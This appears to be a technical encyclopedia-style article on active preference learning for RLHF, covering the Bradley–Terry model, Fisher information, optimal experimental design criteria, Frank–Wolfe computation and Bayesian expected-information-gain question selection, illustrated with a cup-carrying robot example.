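# Choosing which questions to ask people: experimental design, lower bounds and models of how humans answer

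## Choosing which questions to ask a person

Active preference learning is the study of how a system that learns from human judgement should choose the questions it asks people. Usually, a person sees two options, such as two chatbot answers or two movements of a robot arm, and picks the better one. From many of these choices the system estimates a reward function, a rule that gives every option a numerical score, and developers use the scores to train or steer the system's behaviour. Collecting answers takes time and money, and people do not always answer the same question the same way twice, so it matters which pairs they see. Most of the mathematics comes from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that decides which measurements to take when an experimenter can take only a few.

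Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real example of a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A person asked two language models whether they knew who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Anyone who follows the news could have predicted this choice, so it is doubtful that the person's answer was worth paying for.

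### The problem and the loop

The questions come from a pool of candidate comparisons. For language models this pool grows fast because software writes the options. For example, 1,000 prompts with ten completions each yield 45,000 pairs. Another completion costs little and another human label costs a lot, so Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose generating many completions and sending only the most useful pairs to annotators. The reward is unknown and the budget covers a limited number of answers. The task is to find a rule that uses the pool and any answers already collected to choose the next question or batch of questions.

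The system applies such a rule in a loop. It keeps an estimate of the reward and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It scores the candidate questions by how much an answer to each should help, asks a respondent (the person who answers) the best one, updates the estimate, and repeats until the budget runs out or the estimate is good enough. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a version for robots. The robot shows a person two trajectories, keeps a set of sampled reward weights that are plausible given the answers so far, and picks the next pair whose answer should most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

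Some projects cannot wait for each answer before choosing the next question. A design specifies what share of the question budget each candidate question receives, and a fixed design sets all the shares before the first answer arrives. Han and colleagues use a fixed design. They choose a probability distribution over pairs, draw all the comparisons from it and send them out together, because coordinating annotators is expensive and developers often assemble their datasets in advance. In a fully adaptive design, every question can depend on all earlier answers. A batched design is revised only after each round of questions. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the algorithm collects a batch of trajectory pairs and then selects the informative ones, so that several people can answer in parallel.

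Choosing questions adaptively makes both the statistics and the logistics harder. When earlier answers influence later questions, the data are no longer independent measurements, so the textbook error bars need a new justification. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026), for example, relies on a confidence interval whose proof requires a fixed design, in which no question depends on an earlier answer.

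### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn anything from a choice, a system needs a response model, meaning an assumption about how likely each answer is, given what the respondent prefers. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Describe each option by a list of numbers, its features. For a robot these might be speed and distance from obstacles. For a language model they are usually an internal representation of the prompt and response, with 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues. Suppose the reward is linear, so that an option's score is a weighted sum of its features with unknown weights θ. Write z for the features of option A minus those of option B. The margin, the reward difference between the two options, is then zᵀθ, and the model sets

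P(A preferred to B) = σ(zᵀθ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The function σ is the logistic link. It turns any margin into the probability of choosing A, and the log-odds of that choice equal the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 5 gives 0.993. Comparisons with margins close to zero are near-ties. Nearly all the work on the subject uses the logistic link as its reference point. Other links are possible, such as the cumulative normal curve, and people depart from all of them in ways that matter for design.

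The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, and no number of comparisons can determine their absolute level. It also has no separate term for the respondent's consistency, so large weights may mean either strong preferences or mild preferences in a careful person. Later models add a rationality coefficient, which multiplies the margin, to distinguish these cases.

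Fitting is by maximum likelihood: find the weights under which the observed answers are most probable. With yᵢ = 1 when the respondent chose the first option in comparison i and 0 otherwise, the quantity to maximise is

Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ], where pᵢ = σ(zᵢᵀθ).

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues point out. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ. It is zero at the best fit, so the prediction errors yᵢ − pᵢ, weighted by the feature differences, cancel out for every feature.

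### How much one answer is worth

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down the unknown weights. The slope just given yields it directly. One answer contributes (1 − p)z to the slope if the respondent chooses A, which happens with probability p, and −pz if the respondent chooses B. At the true weights these contributions average to zero, and their variance is

p(1 − p)²zzᵀ + (1 − p)p²zzᵀ = p(1 − p)zzᵀ.

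The Fisher information of one comparison is the matrix p(1 − p)zzᵀ. Because of the factor zzᵀ, a comparison gives information only about the combination of weights in which its two options differ. The amount of information is proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. Information from separate answers adds up, and the inverse of the total approximates the variance of the fitted weights once there are enough answers.

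A question adds almost no information when its answer is nearly certain in advance. Suppose that every remaining candidate reward function gives A a 99.9% chance of winning. If the respondent picks A, the answer rules out none of the candidates, because it was equally likely under all of them. The opposite answer would be surprising, but it comes about once in a thousand questions, too rarely to make up for the rest. At a margin of 5, the weight p(1 − p) is only 0.0066, so it takes nearly 38 such answers to provide as much information as one answer at even odds.

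A question can be uninformative even when both answers are equally likely. Two identical options give p = 0.5, but their feature difference is zero, so the answer provides no information. Liu and colleagues therefore look for comparisons with a large feature difference and an uncertain outcome. These requirements can conflict, because a larger feature difference usually means a larger margin, which makes the outcome more predictable.

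### A running example

A small example, used throughout, shows the conflict. Suppose a robot carries a cup, and the person cares a great deal about whether it keeps the cup upright (the first feature, with reward weight 2) and slightly about whether it takes the shorter path (the second, with weight 0.25). The two weights are independent. There are two possible questions. The options in question (1,0) differ by one unit in the first feature only, and those in question (0,1) differ by one unit in the second only. The figures follow from the formulas above, and the last two columns use the large-sample approximation, which is rough for counts as low as ten.

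| Question | Margin | P(better option chosen) | Weight p(1 − p) | Answers for a standard error of 0.2 | Answers until the margin is two standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | about 238 | about 10 |
| (0,1) | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.246 | about 102 | about 260 |

One answer to the near-tie gives more than twice as much information as one answer to the clear question, but about a different weight. A system that asked only (0,1) would never learn whether the person minds spilled coffee. Doubling the contrast to (0,2) raises the information about the second weight from 0.246 to 0.94, but doubling it to (2,0) lowers the information about the first from 0.105 to 0.071, because the answer to (2,0) is almost certain.

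All these numbers depend on the true weights, which are unknown beforehand, so the best questions for learning the reward depend on the reward itself. Han and colleagues cite a 2008 result of Graßhoff and Schwabe that the optimal set of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model can change strongly with the unknown parameters. An older remedy, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* entry credits to E. E. M. van Berkum, is to assume for design purposes that all the parameters are equal. This reduces the problem to an ordinary linear one with known solutions. In the running example, the assumption would rate both questions at 0.25, more than twice the correct figure for the first. Most recent work instead uses a plug-in estimate or an average over plausible weights. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) develops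 a third approach, an information matrix that omits the estimated parameters, and also suggests asking in several rounds. Rounds are a natural way to handle the circularity, because a model fitted to the answers from a broad first round can guide the choice of later questions.

### What the answers are for

The last two columns of the table rank the questions in opposite order. A designer who wants to measure both weights equally well should ask the clear question more often, but one who only wants to know which option is better in each pair should ask the near-tie almost every time. The best question therefore depends on the goal, and researchers pursue at least four.

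The oldest goal is to estimate all the parameters. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) formulates this as choosing, within a fixed budget, the queries that are most informative about the whole weight vector. This goal makes sense when nobody yet knows how developers will use the reward, but it uses queries to improve precision even where no decision depends on it.

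Zhao and Jun want the system to order every pair in the pool correctly, with a stated probability. Their argument depends on where a confidence interval lies as well as how wide it is. If the interval for a pair's margin is wide but entirely above zero, the order is settled and further answers about that pair are wasted, yet a design that only reduces uncertainty would keep asking about it. The order is still open if the interval includes zero, even when the interval is narrow. The goal requires that no pair be exactly tied, since a tied pair has no correct order.

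Finding the best option is a less demanding goal. Success is usually measured by the gap in reward between the best response and the one the system picks, on the prompt where that gap is largest. Zhao and Jun object that a model can score perfectly on this measure by recognising the best of three responses, even if it confuses the other two. This is a serious problem for a reward model that guides training, because it has to compare many mediocre answers before good ones appear. It matters less for an assistant that shows a user one answer, since the assistant only needs to identify the best one.

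The fourth goal is a good policy, meaning the probability distribution from which a trained model draws its responses. Han and colleagues judge a design by the expected reward of the final policy, minus a penalty for straying from the model that training started with. They remark that earlier designs aimed at ranking accuracy, regret (the reward lost through poor choices) or parameter estimates, which are only indirectly linked to the final model. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) likewise judges a learned reward by the loss of the policy it induces. In the cup example, a robot that gets the second preference backwards loses 0.25 units of reward each time the choice comes up, while one that gets the first backwards loses 2. If the goal is to order every pair correctly, these mistakes count equally. Han and colleagues' objective is a better fit for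 a developer whose only product is the trained policy, because ordering near-ties correctly improves accuracy where mistakes lose the least reward.

### Where the ideas come from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone was scaling qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens and children's drawings. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* used the inconsistency of people's judgments to measure these qualities. An observer's impression of each specimen varies from one occasion to the next, so the proportion of times one specimen is judged better than another shows how far apart the two are on a hidden scale. Thurstone also saw that observed proportions of .99 and .55 are not equally reliable, and he gave each a weight that depends only on the proportion, an early weighting related to p(1 − p).

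Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* entry credits A. Springall with later adding features to the model, by making the logarithm of an item's worth linear in measured variables, and notes that such a model can answer questions of optimal design. Bradley's review, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport among the main applications. Market researchers developed a related method, conjoint analysis, in which shoppers choose between product descriptions and the analyst infers how much they value each attribute.

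The theory of choosing measurements developed separately. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's information theory to score an experiment by how much it is expected to add to prior knowledge. He intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision, the same distinction as between estimating a reward and training a policy. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, report that the measure has since been widely used, including for optimal design. Around 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz treated a design as a probability distribution over possible measurements, and Han and colleagues still define a design that way.

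The practice of choosing each question based on earlier answers comes from testing. In psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli, experimenters make a tone louder or softer depending on the last response, so that most trials fall near the threshold of hearing. Computerised exams adjust the difficulty of their questions in the same way. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, uses the Rasch model, a logistic model of test answers, to show that the best next question is one the candidate has an even chance of getting right.

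Robotics researchers adopted these tools because each comparison provides so little information. A demonstration records a person's action at every step, whereas a choice between two trajectories yields at most one bit. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives this as the reason for active querying and applies the method to simulated driving, home robots and leg exoskeletons.

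Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the loop to deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long, averaging three to five seconds per question. A neural network fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to the contractors' choices, allowing a 10% chance that the person answered at random, and a second network learned to act on that reward. The agent learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot movements they tried from half an hour to five hours of human time per task, with feedback on under 1% of its interactions. To choose questions, they trained several reward predictors and asked about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. They called this rule a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks.

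Language-model developers kept the reward model. In the pipeline that OpenAI's InstructGPT popularised in 2022, annotators compare model responses, a reward model is trained on the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then uses its scores to train the language model. Direct Preference Optimization, introduced a year later, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, but still assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Developers have been slower to adopt methods for selecting questions. The common practice that Han and colleagues describe follows a fixed routine of generating a few completions for each prompt, then labelling one pair or all of them.

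## Optimal design criteria for comparison questions

A designer who can pay for 1,000 answers could divide them among the candidate questions in countless ways, and needs a score to compare the divisions. The first step is to turn a design into an information matrix. Write πᵢ for the share of the budget that goes to question i, zᵢ for the question's feature difference, and wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for its logistic weight, which is small when the answer is predictable. Information adds up across answers, so the average information per answer is

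M(π) = Σᵢ πᵢwᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ.

After n answers, the covariance matrix of the estimated reward weights is roughly M⁻¹/n. A fixed number of answers cannot minimize every variance at once, because an answer used to estimate one weight often doesn't help estimate another. An optimality criterion reduces the covariance matrix to a single number, and the choice of criterion determines which errors count most.

### Four criteria

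D-optimality maximises the determinant of M, or equivalently its logarithm. The reward weights that remain plausible after n answers form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and its volume shrinks as the determinant grows. The determinant is zero if any combination of reward weights goes unmeasured, so maximising it avoids designs with such gaps. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the criterion as encouraging information to spread across all directions. Recording path length in centimetres instead of metres doesn't change the D-optimal shares. But an ellipsoid with a small volume can be long and thin, so a D-optimal design may measure one combination much less precisely than the rest.

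A-optimality minimises the trace of M⁻¹, which is the sum of the variances of the individual reward weights. It protects against a large total squared error, but the share of questions it gives to each comparison changes with the units of the features.

A G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance of the predicted log-odds over all questions in the pool. For a question z, this variance is zᵀM⁻¹z/n. The criterion protects against a reward model that is accurate on most comparisons and badly wrong on one.

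Transductive optimality, also written XY-optimality, separates the questions X that people can answer from the comparisons Y that the system must get right. For instance, annotators may only have the patience for short clips, while the reward has to rank whole trajectories. The design puts its shares on X and minimises the largest value of yᵀM⁻¹y over Y, which avoids using questions to gain precision that no later decision needs. V-optimality replaces the largest value with an average. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues use it to concentrate on the image prompts they want to personalise.

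The cup-carrying robot example shows how much the criteria can differ. The logistic weight is 0.105 for the clear question (1,0) and 0.246 for the near-tie (0,1). The table gives the best split between the two questions under each criterion, and the standard errors after 100 answers.

| Criterion | Split with logistic weights, (1,0) to (0,1) | Split without them | Standard errors of the two reward weights |
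|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.44 and 0.29 |
| A | 60/40 | 50/50 | 0.40 and 0.32 |
| G, on the log-odds | 70/30 | 50/50 | 0.37 and 0.37 |
| Transductive, with (0,1) as the only target | 0/100 | 0/100 | no estimate and 0.20 |

If π is the share of the clear question, M is diagonal with entries 0.105π and 0.246(1 − π), so its determinant is 0.105 × 0.246 × π(1 − π). The logistic weights, 0.105 and 0.246, contribute only a constant factor, so a 50/50 split maximizes the determinant whatever their values. An equal split is also best in any pool with exactly as many independent questions as reward weights.

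For G-optimality, the two variances are 1/(0.105π) and 1/(0.246(1 − π)). Moving budget to one question lowers its variance and raises the other's, so the larger variance is smallest when the two are equal. An answer to the near-tie gives 2.34 times as much information as an answer to the clear question, so the clear question needs 2.34 times as many answers to reach the same precision, or 70% of the budget. A-optimality minimizes the sum of the variances instead of the larger one, which makes the best shares proportional to 1/√w. Without the logistic weights, the two questions are equally informative and all three criteria split the budget evenly.

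The G-optimal split is an odd way to divide the answers if the goal is to order both pairs. After 100 answers, the clear pair's margin of 2 is more than five standard errors from zero, while the near-tie's margin of 0.25 is less than one standard error away. None of these criteria accounts for how far a margin is from zero, so later work builds designs around the near-ties.

### The equivalence theorem

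In ordinary linear regression every measurement is equally noisy, the logistic weights drop out, and D- and G-optimality always lead to the same designs. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved this in 1960. Let V(π) = Σᵢ πᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ, and suppose the feature differences in the pool span all d dimensions. Then these statements are equivalent:

- π maximises log det V(π).
- π minimises the largest value of zᵢᵀV⁻¹zᵢ in the pool.
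- The largest value of zᵢᵀV⁻¹zᵢ equals d.

A D-optimal design also minimizes the largest prediction variance across questions. The derivative of log det V with respect to πᵢ is zᵢᵀV⁻¹zᵢ, the prediction variance of question i, so adding budget to a question raises the determinant fastest where the current design predicts worst. The average of these variances, weighted by the shares πᵢ, is always the trace of V⁻¹V, which is d, so the largest variance is at least d. If it is above d, shifting a little budget to that question increases the determinant, so the design was not D-optimal. The largest variance of a D-optimal design is therefore exactly d, the minimum for any design.

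The theorem lets us test a finished design by comparing its largest variance with d. Because log det V is concave, the design's log-determinant falls short of the optimum by at most the amount by which that variance exceeds d. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to questions that each contain a list of options, and shows that some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 questions. With ten features, that is at most 55 questions, even if the pool holds millions.

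For comparisons, the theorem applies to the rescaled vectors √wᵢzᵢ, so it does not contradict the table. A D-optimal design therefore minimises the largest value of wᵢzᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ. In the cup example, this value is 2 for both questions under the 50/50 split, which equals the number of features, as the theorem requires. Dividing the value by n gives the ratio of the variance of the predicted choice probability to the variance of a single answer. The 70/30 split instead equalises errors on the log-odds scale.

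### Computing a design

Choosing the best set of whole questions is a combinatorial problem, and Schacht and colleagues note that it is typically NP-hard. The standard remedy is to relax it by allowing any non-negative shares that add up to one. The log-determinant is concave in the shares, so a search that climbs steadily cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum. The usual method is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956:

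1. Start with a design that measures every direction.
2. Compute each candidate's prediction variance under the current design.
3. Pick the candidate with the largest variance.
4. Give it a fraction α of the whole budget and scale all the existing shares by 1 − α, choosing the α that makes the determinant largest.
5. Repeat until the largest variance is close to d.

Suppose we ignore the logistic weights and start the search for the robot's design with 90% of the budget on the clear question and 10% on the near-tie. The variances are 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 for the clear question and 1/0.1 = 10 for the near-tie, so the near-tie gains budget. The best α is 4/9, which takes the design to 50/50 in one step.

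Each Frank–Wolfe step adds at most one new question, so the design stays sparse. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason for preferring Frank–Wolfe to ordinary gradient methods. The search for the largest variance takes the most computation. With 1,000 items there are about 500,000 pairs to scan, or 166 million triples if people rank three items at a time. The paper's algorithm, DopeWolfe, scans only a random sample of the candidates at each step and stores intermediate results for reuse. For infinite pools, *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) relies on a result of Hazan and Karnin. Given a routine that finds the best option for any reward, about d² log d calls to it produce a design on d questions whose worst variance is within a factor of order √d of the optimum.

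The last stage is rounding the shares to whole numbers of answers, because 70% of 25 answers is 17.5. Rounding every non-zero share up adds at most d(d+1)/2 questions to the budget, where d is the number of features. This is harmless with ten features, but with the 768 numbers of a small language model's representation, the limit is 295,296 extra questions. That exceeds most annotation budgets, so the guarantee is of little use. Dope, the algorithm in Mukherjee and colleagues' paper, draws questions at random according to the shares, although the proofs assume for simplicity that the shares already give whole numbers.

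You can also build the set greedily, without computing shares, by adding whichever question increases the log-determinant most at each step. Adding z increases it by log(1 + zᵀV⁻¹z), so the greedy choice is again the question with the largest prediction variance. A given question adds less as the set grows, so the greedy method is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the largest possible gain.

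### The information depends on the unknown reward

In linear regression a designer can do all of this before collecting any data, but with comparisons the logistic weights depend on the reward that the designer is trying to estimate. Suppose the designer can choose how strongly the two options differ in one feature. A contrast of c units gives information c²p(1 − p) about that feature's reward weight. This is greatest when the margin is about 2.4, where people pick the better option 92% of the time. The best contrast is therefore 1.2 units if the reward weight is 2 and 9.6 units if it is 0.25.

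A design that ignores the logistic weights always favours larger contrasts. If the pool in the cup example also contained (2,0), the unweighted D-optimal design would use it instead of (1,0), and each answer about keeping the cup upright would give about a third less information. The logistic weights made no difference to the D-optimal design earlier only because the pool had no alternatives.

In some models, the information from a question depends on the answer. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) uses an approximate updating rule with this property, so its selection policy maximises the expected increase in the log-determinant.

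### Leaving the logistic weights out

The simplest remedy is to design as if the problem were linear. Mukherjee and colleagues do this in Dope, where each question is a prompt with K candidate answers and a person either rates every answer or ranks them all. For rankings they assume the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best answer, then of the best of those left, and so on. They replace the part of the information that depends on the reward with a constant lower bound and compute a D-optimal design for what remains. Each list contributes several feature vectors at once, so the best lists can differ from those a design over single vectors would suggest. In a four-prompt example on their conference poster, the list design samples prompts 2, 3 and 4, while the traditional design samples 1, 3 and 4.

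They prove that, after n rankings, the largest squared prediction error over the lists is at most of order K⁶d²/n, though they note that the dependence on K may not be tight. For ratings, the factor K⁶ disappears. Uniform sampling has no such guarantee. If only one of L lists gives information about some feature, uniform sampling picks that list once in L questions on average, and the same proof gives an error of order dL/n. Their bound on the probability of misordering a pair falls exponentially with n times the squared margin, so a pair with a tenth of the margin needs a hundred times as many answers to keep the same exponent.

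Their assumptions keep all margins at 2 or below, so the logistic weights range only from 0.105 to 0.25 and leaving them out does limited damage. They also tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit for pairs. In *Dual Active Learning*, whose method also chooses the annotator, Liu, Shi and Sun object that a design based on a linear approximation is not guaranteed to be optimal. That is correct, but how much it matters depends on the range of margins.

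In the experiments, Dope reached the lowest ranking loss, which is the number of misordered pairs per list. Nectar is a dataset with seven chatbot answers to each question. On 2,000 of its questions, with five of the answers to each, Dope needed 150 rankings to match its closest rival's result with 500. On 2,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, it needed 300 answers where its rivals, including uniform sampling, needed 1,000. However, Mukherjee and colleagues did not ask people the selected questions. They simulated the answers from a Plackett–Luce model fitted to each dataset, so the assumed response model was exactly right. They had also compressed the text representations to between 36 and 100 features. They believe that Dope is near-optimal but do not prove a matching lower bound, and they concede that a design aimed at prediction error may not be the best one for ranking. Thekumparampil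 and colleagues also call their own bound "likely near-optimal" without proving a lower bound.

### Plugging in an estimate

A designer can also estimate the reward from the answers so far and compute the logistic weights as if that estimate were true. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) do this for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*. They assume a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a sum of fixed features with weights θ, plus a constant for the prompt. The log-odds that an annotator prefers the first response are then β(φᵀθ − b), where φ is the feature difference between the two responses, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and b is the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities under that model. One answer contributes β²p(1 − p)φφᵀ to the information matrix, where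 p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response. If the policy is identical to the reference model, the log-odds are zero for every pair, so the logistic weights p(1 − p) are all equal until training changes the policy.

Their algorithm, ADPO, refits the policy, recomputes the weights, and selects for labelling the prompt that most increases the log-determinant, using each prompt at most once. To save computation, they refit only when the number of labels has doubled, and consider 256 random candidates per selection instead of the whole pool. A variant, ADPO+, selects from comparisons that people have already labelled, so it reduces the training data but not the annotation.

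Kveton and colleagues prove that the largest error in the log-odds over the pool shrinks like d/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The error in the predicted choice probabilities is at most a quarter as large. Squaring d/√n gives d²/n, the same rate as Dope's, so the theory does not show that plugging in an estimate is better than ignoring the weights. The proof requires a lower limit on the logistic weights and a sufficiently diverse pool. It covers the policy's log-odds but not the reward the policy earns. It also treats the features as fixed, whereas DPO training of a language model usually changes the layers that produce them. Kveton and colleagues report that the method performs well on log-linear policies and on language models. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin et al. (2026) have since derived a selection criterion for non-linear rewards that uses the language model itself as the reward model. They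 report better results than existing methods on several models and preference datasets.

A plug-in design is weakest at the start, when its estimates come from only a handful of answers. A large error in these estimates distorts every logistic weight. A question whose answer seems certain under a bad estimate gets almost no weight, even though it may be the one that would have corrected the estimate.

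### Averaging over a prior

Averaging over many plausible rewards avoids relying on a single guess. Schacht and colleagues do a version of this for text-to-image models. Several policies each write a prompt word by word, an image model turns the prompts into pictures, and the user picks a favourite. The aim is to find policies whose prompts produce informative choices. Because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, Schacht and colleagues instead optimise how often each policy visits each state. This makes the problem concave, and each Frank–Wolfe step becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the gradient as the reward.

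To remove the unknown taste, they replace each choice probability p with its average under an uninformative prior, which is 1/K for K options. For pairs, this average is exact under a Gaussian prior centred on zero, but the information depends on p(1 − p), whose average is 1/4 minus the variance of p. Suppose the robot's first reward weight is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The average probability of choosing the first option in (1,0) is then 0.5, which gives p(1 − p) = 0.25, but the true value is 0.105 in both cases. Because the approximation sets p(1 − p) to 0.25 for every pair, it gives the same design as leaving that factor out. Averaging the information matrix or its log-determinant over the prior would account for the variance of p.

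Schacht and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most a constant times the inverse of the information at the true reward, and that Frank–Wolfe finds the best design for the approximate objective when the set of states is finite. They do not prove that this design is close to the best one for the user's actual taste. They also assume in their theory that the user compares single states, while their experiments use partial prompts. A theorem connects the two only if a prompt's features are the sum of its parts' features, which may not hold for the embeddings they use.

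The tests used simulated users rather than human subjects. In one, the user's taste was the embedding of a sentence about warm colours and bright sunshine, and the designed questions recovered it with fewer interactions than random ones. In another, GPT-4.1-mini picked the best of four images for ten styles, such as noir and watercolour. The fitted model predicted about 60% of held-out choices, against 25% for guessing. It kept that level with little training data, while random questioning did worse as the data shrank.

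### Updating in rounds

Asking in rounds, with a broad first round, addresses the bad start. Schacht and colleagues describe a variant that uses equal choice probabilities in the first round and estimated ones afterwards. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das et al. (2025) repeatedly ask about the most uncertain prompts. They prove that the resulting policy is optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor and a potentially large constant for the non-linearity of the response model.

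Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask questions in rounds for an agent that must act to produce the trajectories it asks about. Choosing the most informative pair of policies is computationally intractable in this setting, so the algorithm draws a reward at random from a distribution around the current estimate and trains a policy for it. It records one trajectory from that policy and one from a policy trained on the last estimate. It keeps recording pairs without asking anyone about them until the determinant of the design matrix has grown by a set factor, 1 + C. It then selects questions by greedy D-optimal design and stops asking once the chosen questions reach the determinant that the whole batch would have given.

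These lazy updates keep the number of rounds small. With ten features, 10,000 recorded pairs, a threshold of doubling and the remaining constants set to one, the upper bound is about 100 rounds. With d features, the total regret over T pairs grows like √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the reciprocal of the smallest possible logistic weight. If the largest margin is u, κ equals eᵘ + 2 + e⁻ᵘ, which is about 9.5 for a margin of 2 and 150 for a margin of 5. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues accept this factor because updating the unweighted matrix takes little computation, and because using a weighted matrix in earlier work only moved the factor to a later step of the proof.

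Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' evidence that selection reduces the number of questions comes from a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole and the task's built-in reward supplies the preferences. Over ten runs, the version with optimal design reached the highest performance with significantly fewer questions than the versions without it. They do not prove that selection reduces the number of questions, and they cite a result that, in the worst case, any method whose regret grows like √T needs a number of questions proportional to T. They ask for tests on harder tasks with real feedback.

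## Selecting the next question by expected information gain

The designs above summarize the information about the reward as one estimate and a covariance matrix. A Bayesian system instead keeps a probability distribution over all the rewards it considers possible, called the prior before the first question and the posterior after some answers. After each answer, the system applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate reward's probability by the probability of that answer if the candidate were the true reward, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. A misleading first answer lowers the probability of the rewards that fit it poorly but doesn't eliminate them.

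The system predicts the answers to each candidate question, works out how much each answer would narrow the posterior, and asks the question with the largest average narrowing. This average is the expected information gain, also called the mutual information between the answer and the reward.

### Deriving the rule

Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. For reward weights θ and the answer y to a given question, the expected information gain is

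I = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y)],

the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. Lindley's 1956 measure has this form, but it is hard to compute directly. The reward may have hundreds of weights, and the formula needs a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate. For a pool of 500,000 pairs, that means a million updates per question.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both problems by moving the calculation from rewards to answers. By Bayes' rule, P(θ | y)/P(θ) equals P(y | θ)/P(y), so

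I = E[log₂ P(θ | y)/P(θ)] = E[log₂ P(y | θ)/P(y)] = H(y) − E_θ[H(y | θ)].

The last form is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the expected entropy of the answer given the reward. Both terms concern a single two-way choice, and both use only the current posterior. In practice the system draws M sample rewards from the posterior, computes the probability pₘ of choosing option A under each, and scores the question as

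h(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ h(pₘ), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and p̄ is the average of the pₘ.

The first term is large when the system cannot predict the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the reward were known exactly, because the respondent is inconsistent. Subtracting it lowers the score of questions that the person would answer almost at random. The best questions are those for which the plausible rewards give confident but conflicting predictions, so Houlsby and colleagues named the rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

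Suppose two equally likely rewards remain, and they predict log-odds of +2 and −2 for answer A to a question. The probability of A is 0.88 under one reward and 0.12 under the other. The average is 0.5, so the predicted answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Under either reward alone the entropy is 0.53 bits, so the answer gives about 0.47 bits of information. The original formula gives the same result, because after an answer the two rewards have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and their entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.53. If both rewards predict 50/50, both entropies are 1 bit and the answer gives no information.

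When the posterior is narrow, the expected information gain is close to ½p(1 − p) times the variance of the margin (in nats; dividing by ln 2 gives bits). Greedy D-optimal design with logistic weights ranks questions by the same product, so the two methods differ mainly at the start, while very different rewards are still plausible.

### Older rules and where they fail

Several older rules use only part of this formula. The table applies them to five questions, again with two equally likely rewards.

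| Margins under the two rewards | Predicted chance of A | Entropy of the predicted answer (bits) | Committee vote | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | tie | 0.50 | 0 |
| +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1–1 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| +2 and −2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1–1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| +5 and −5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1–1 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| +5 and +2 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 2–0 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

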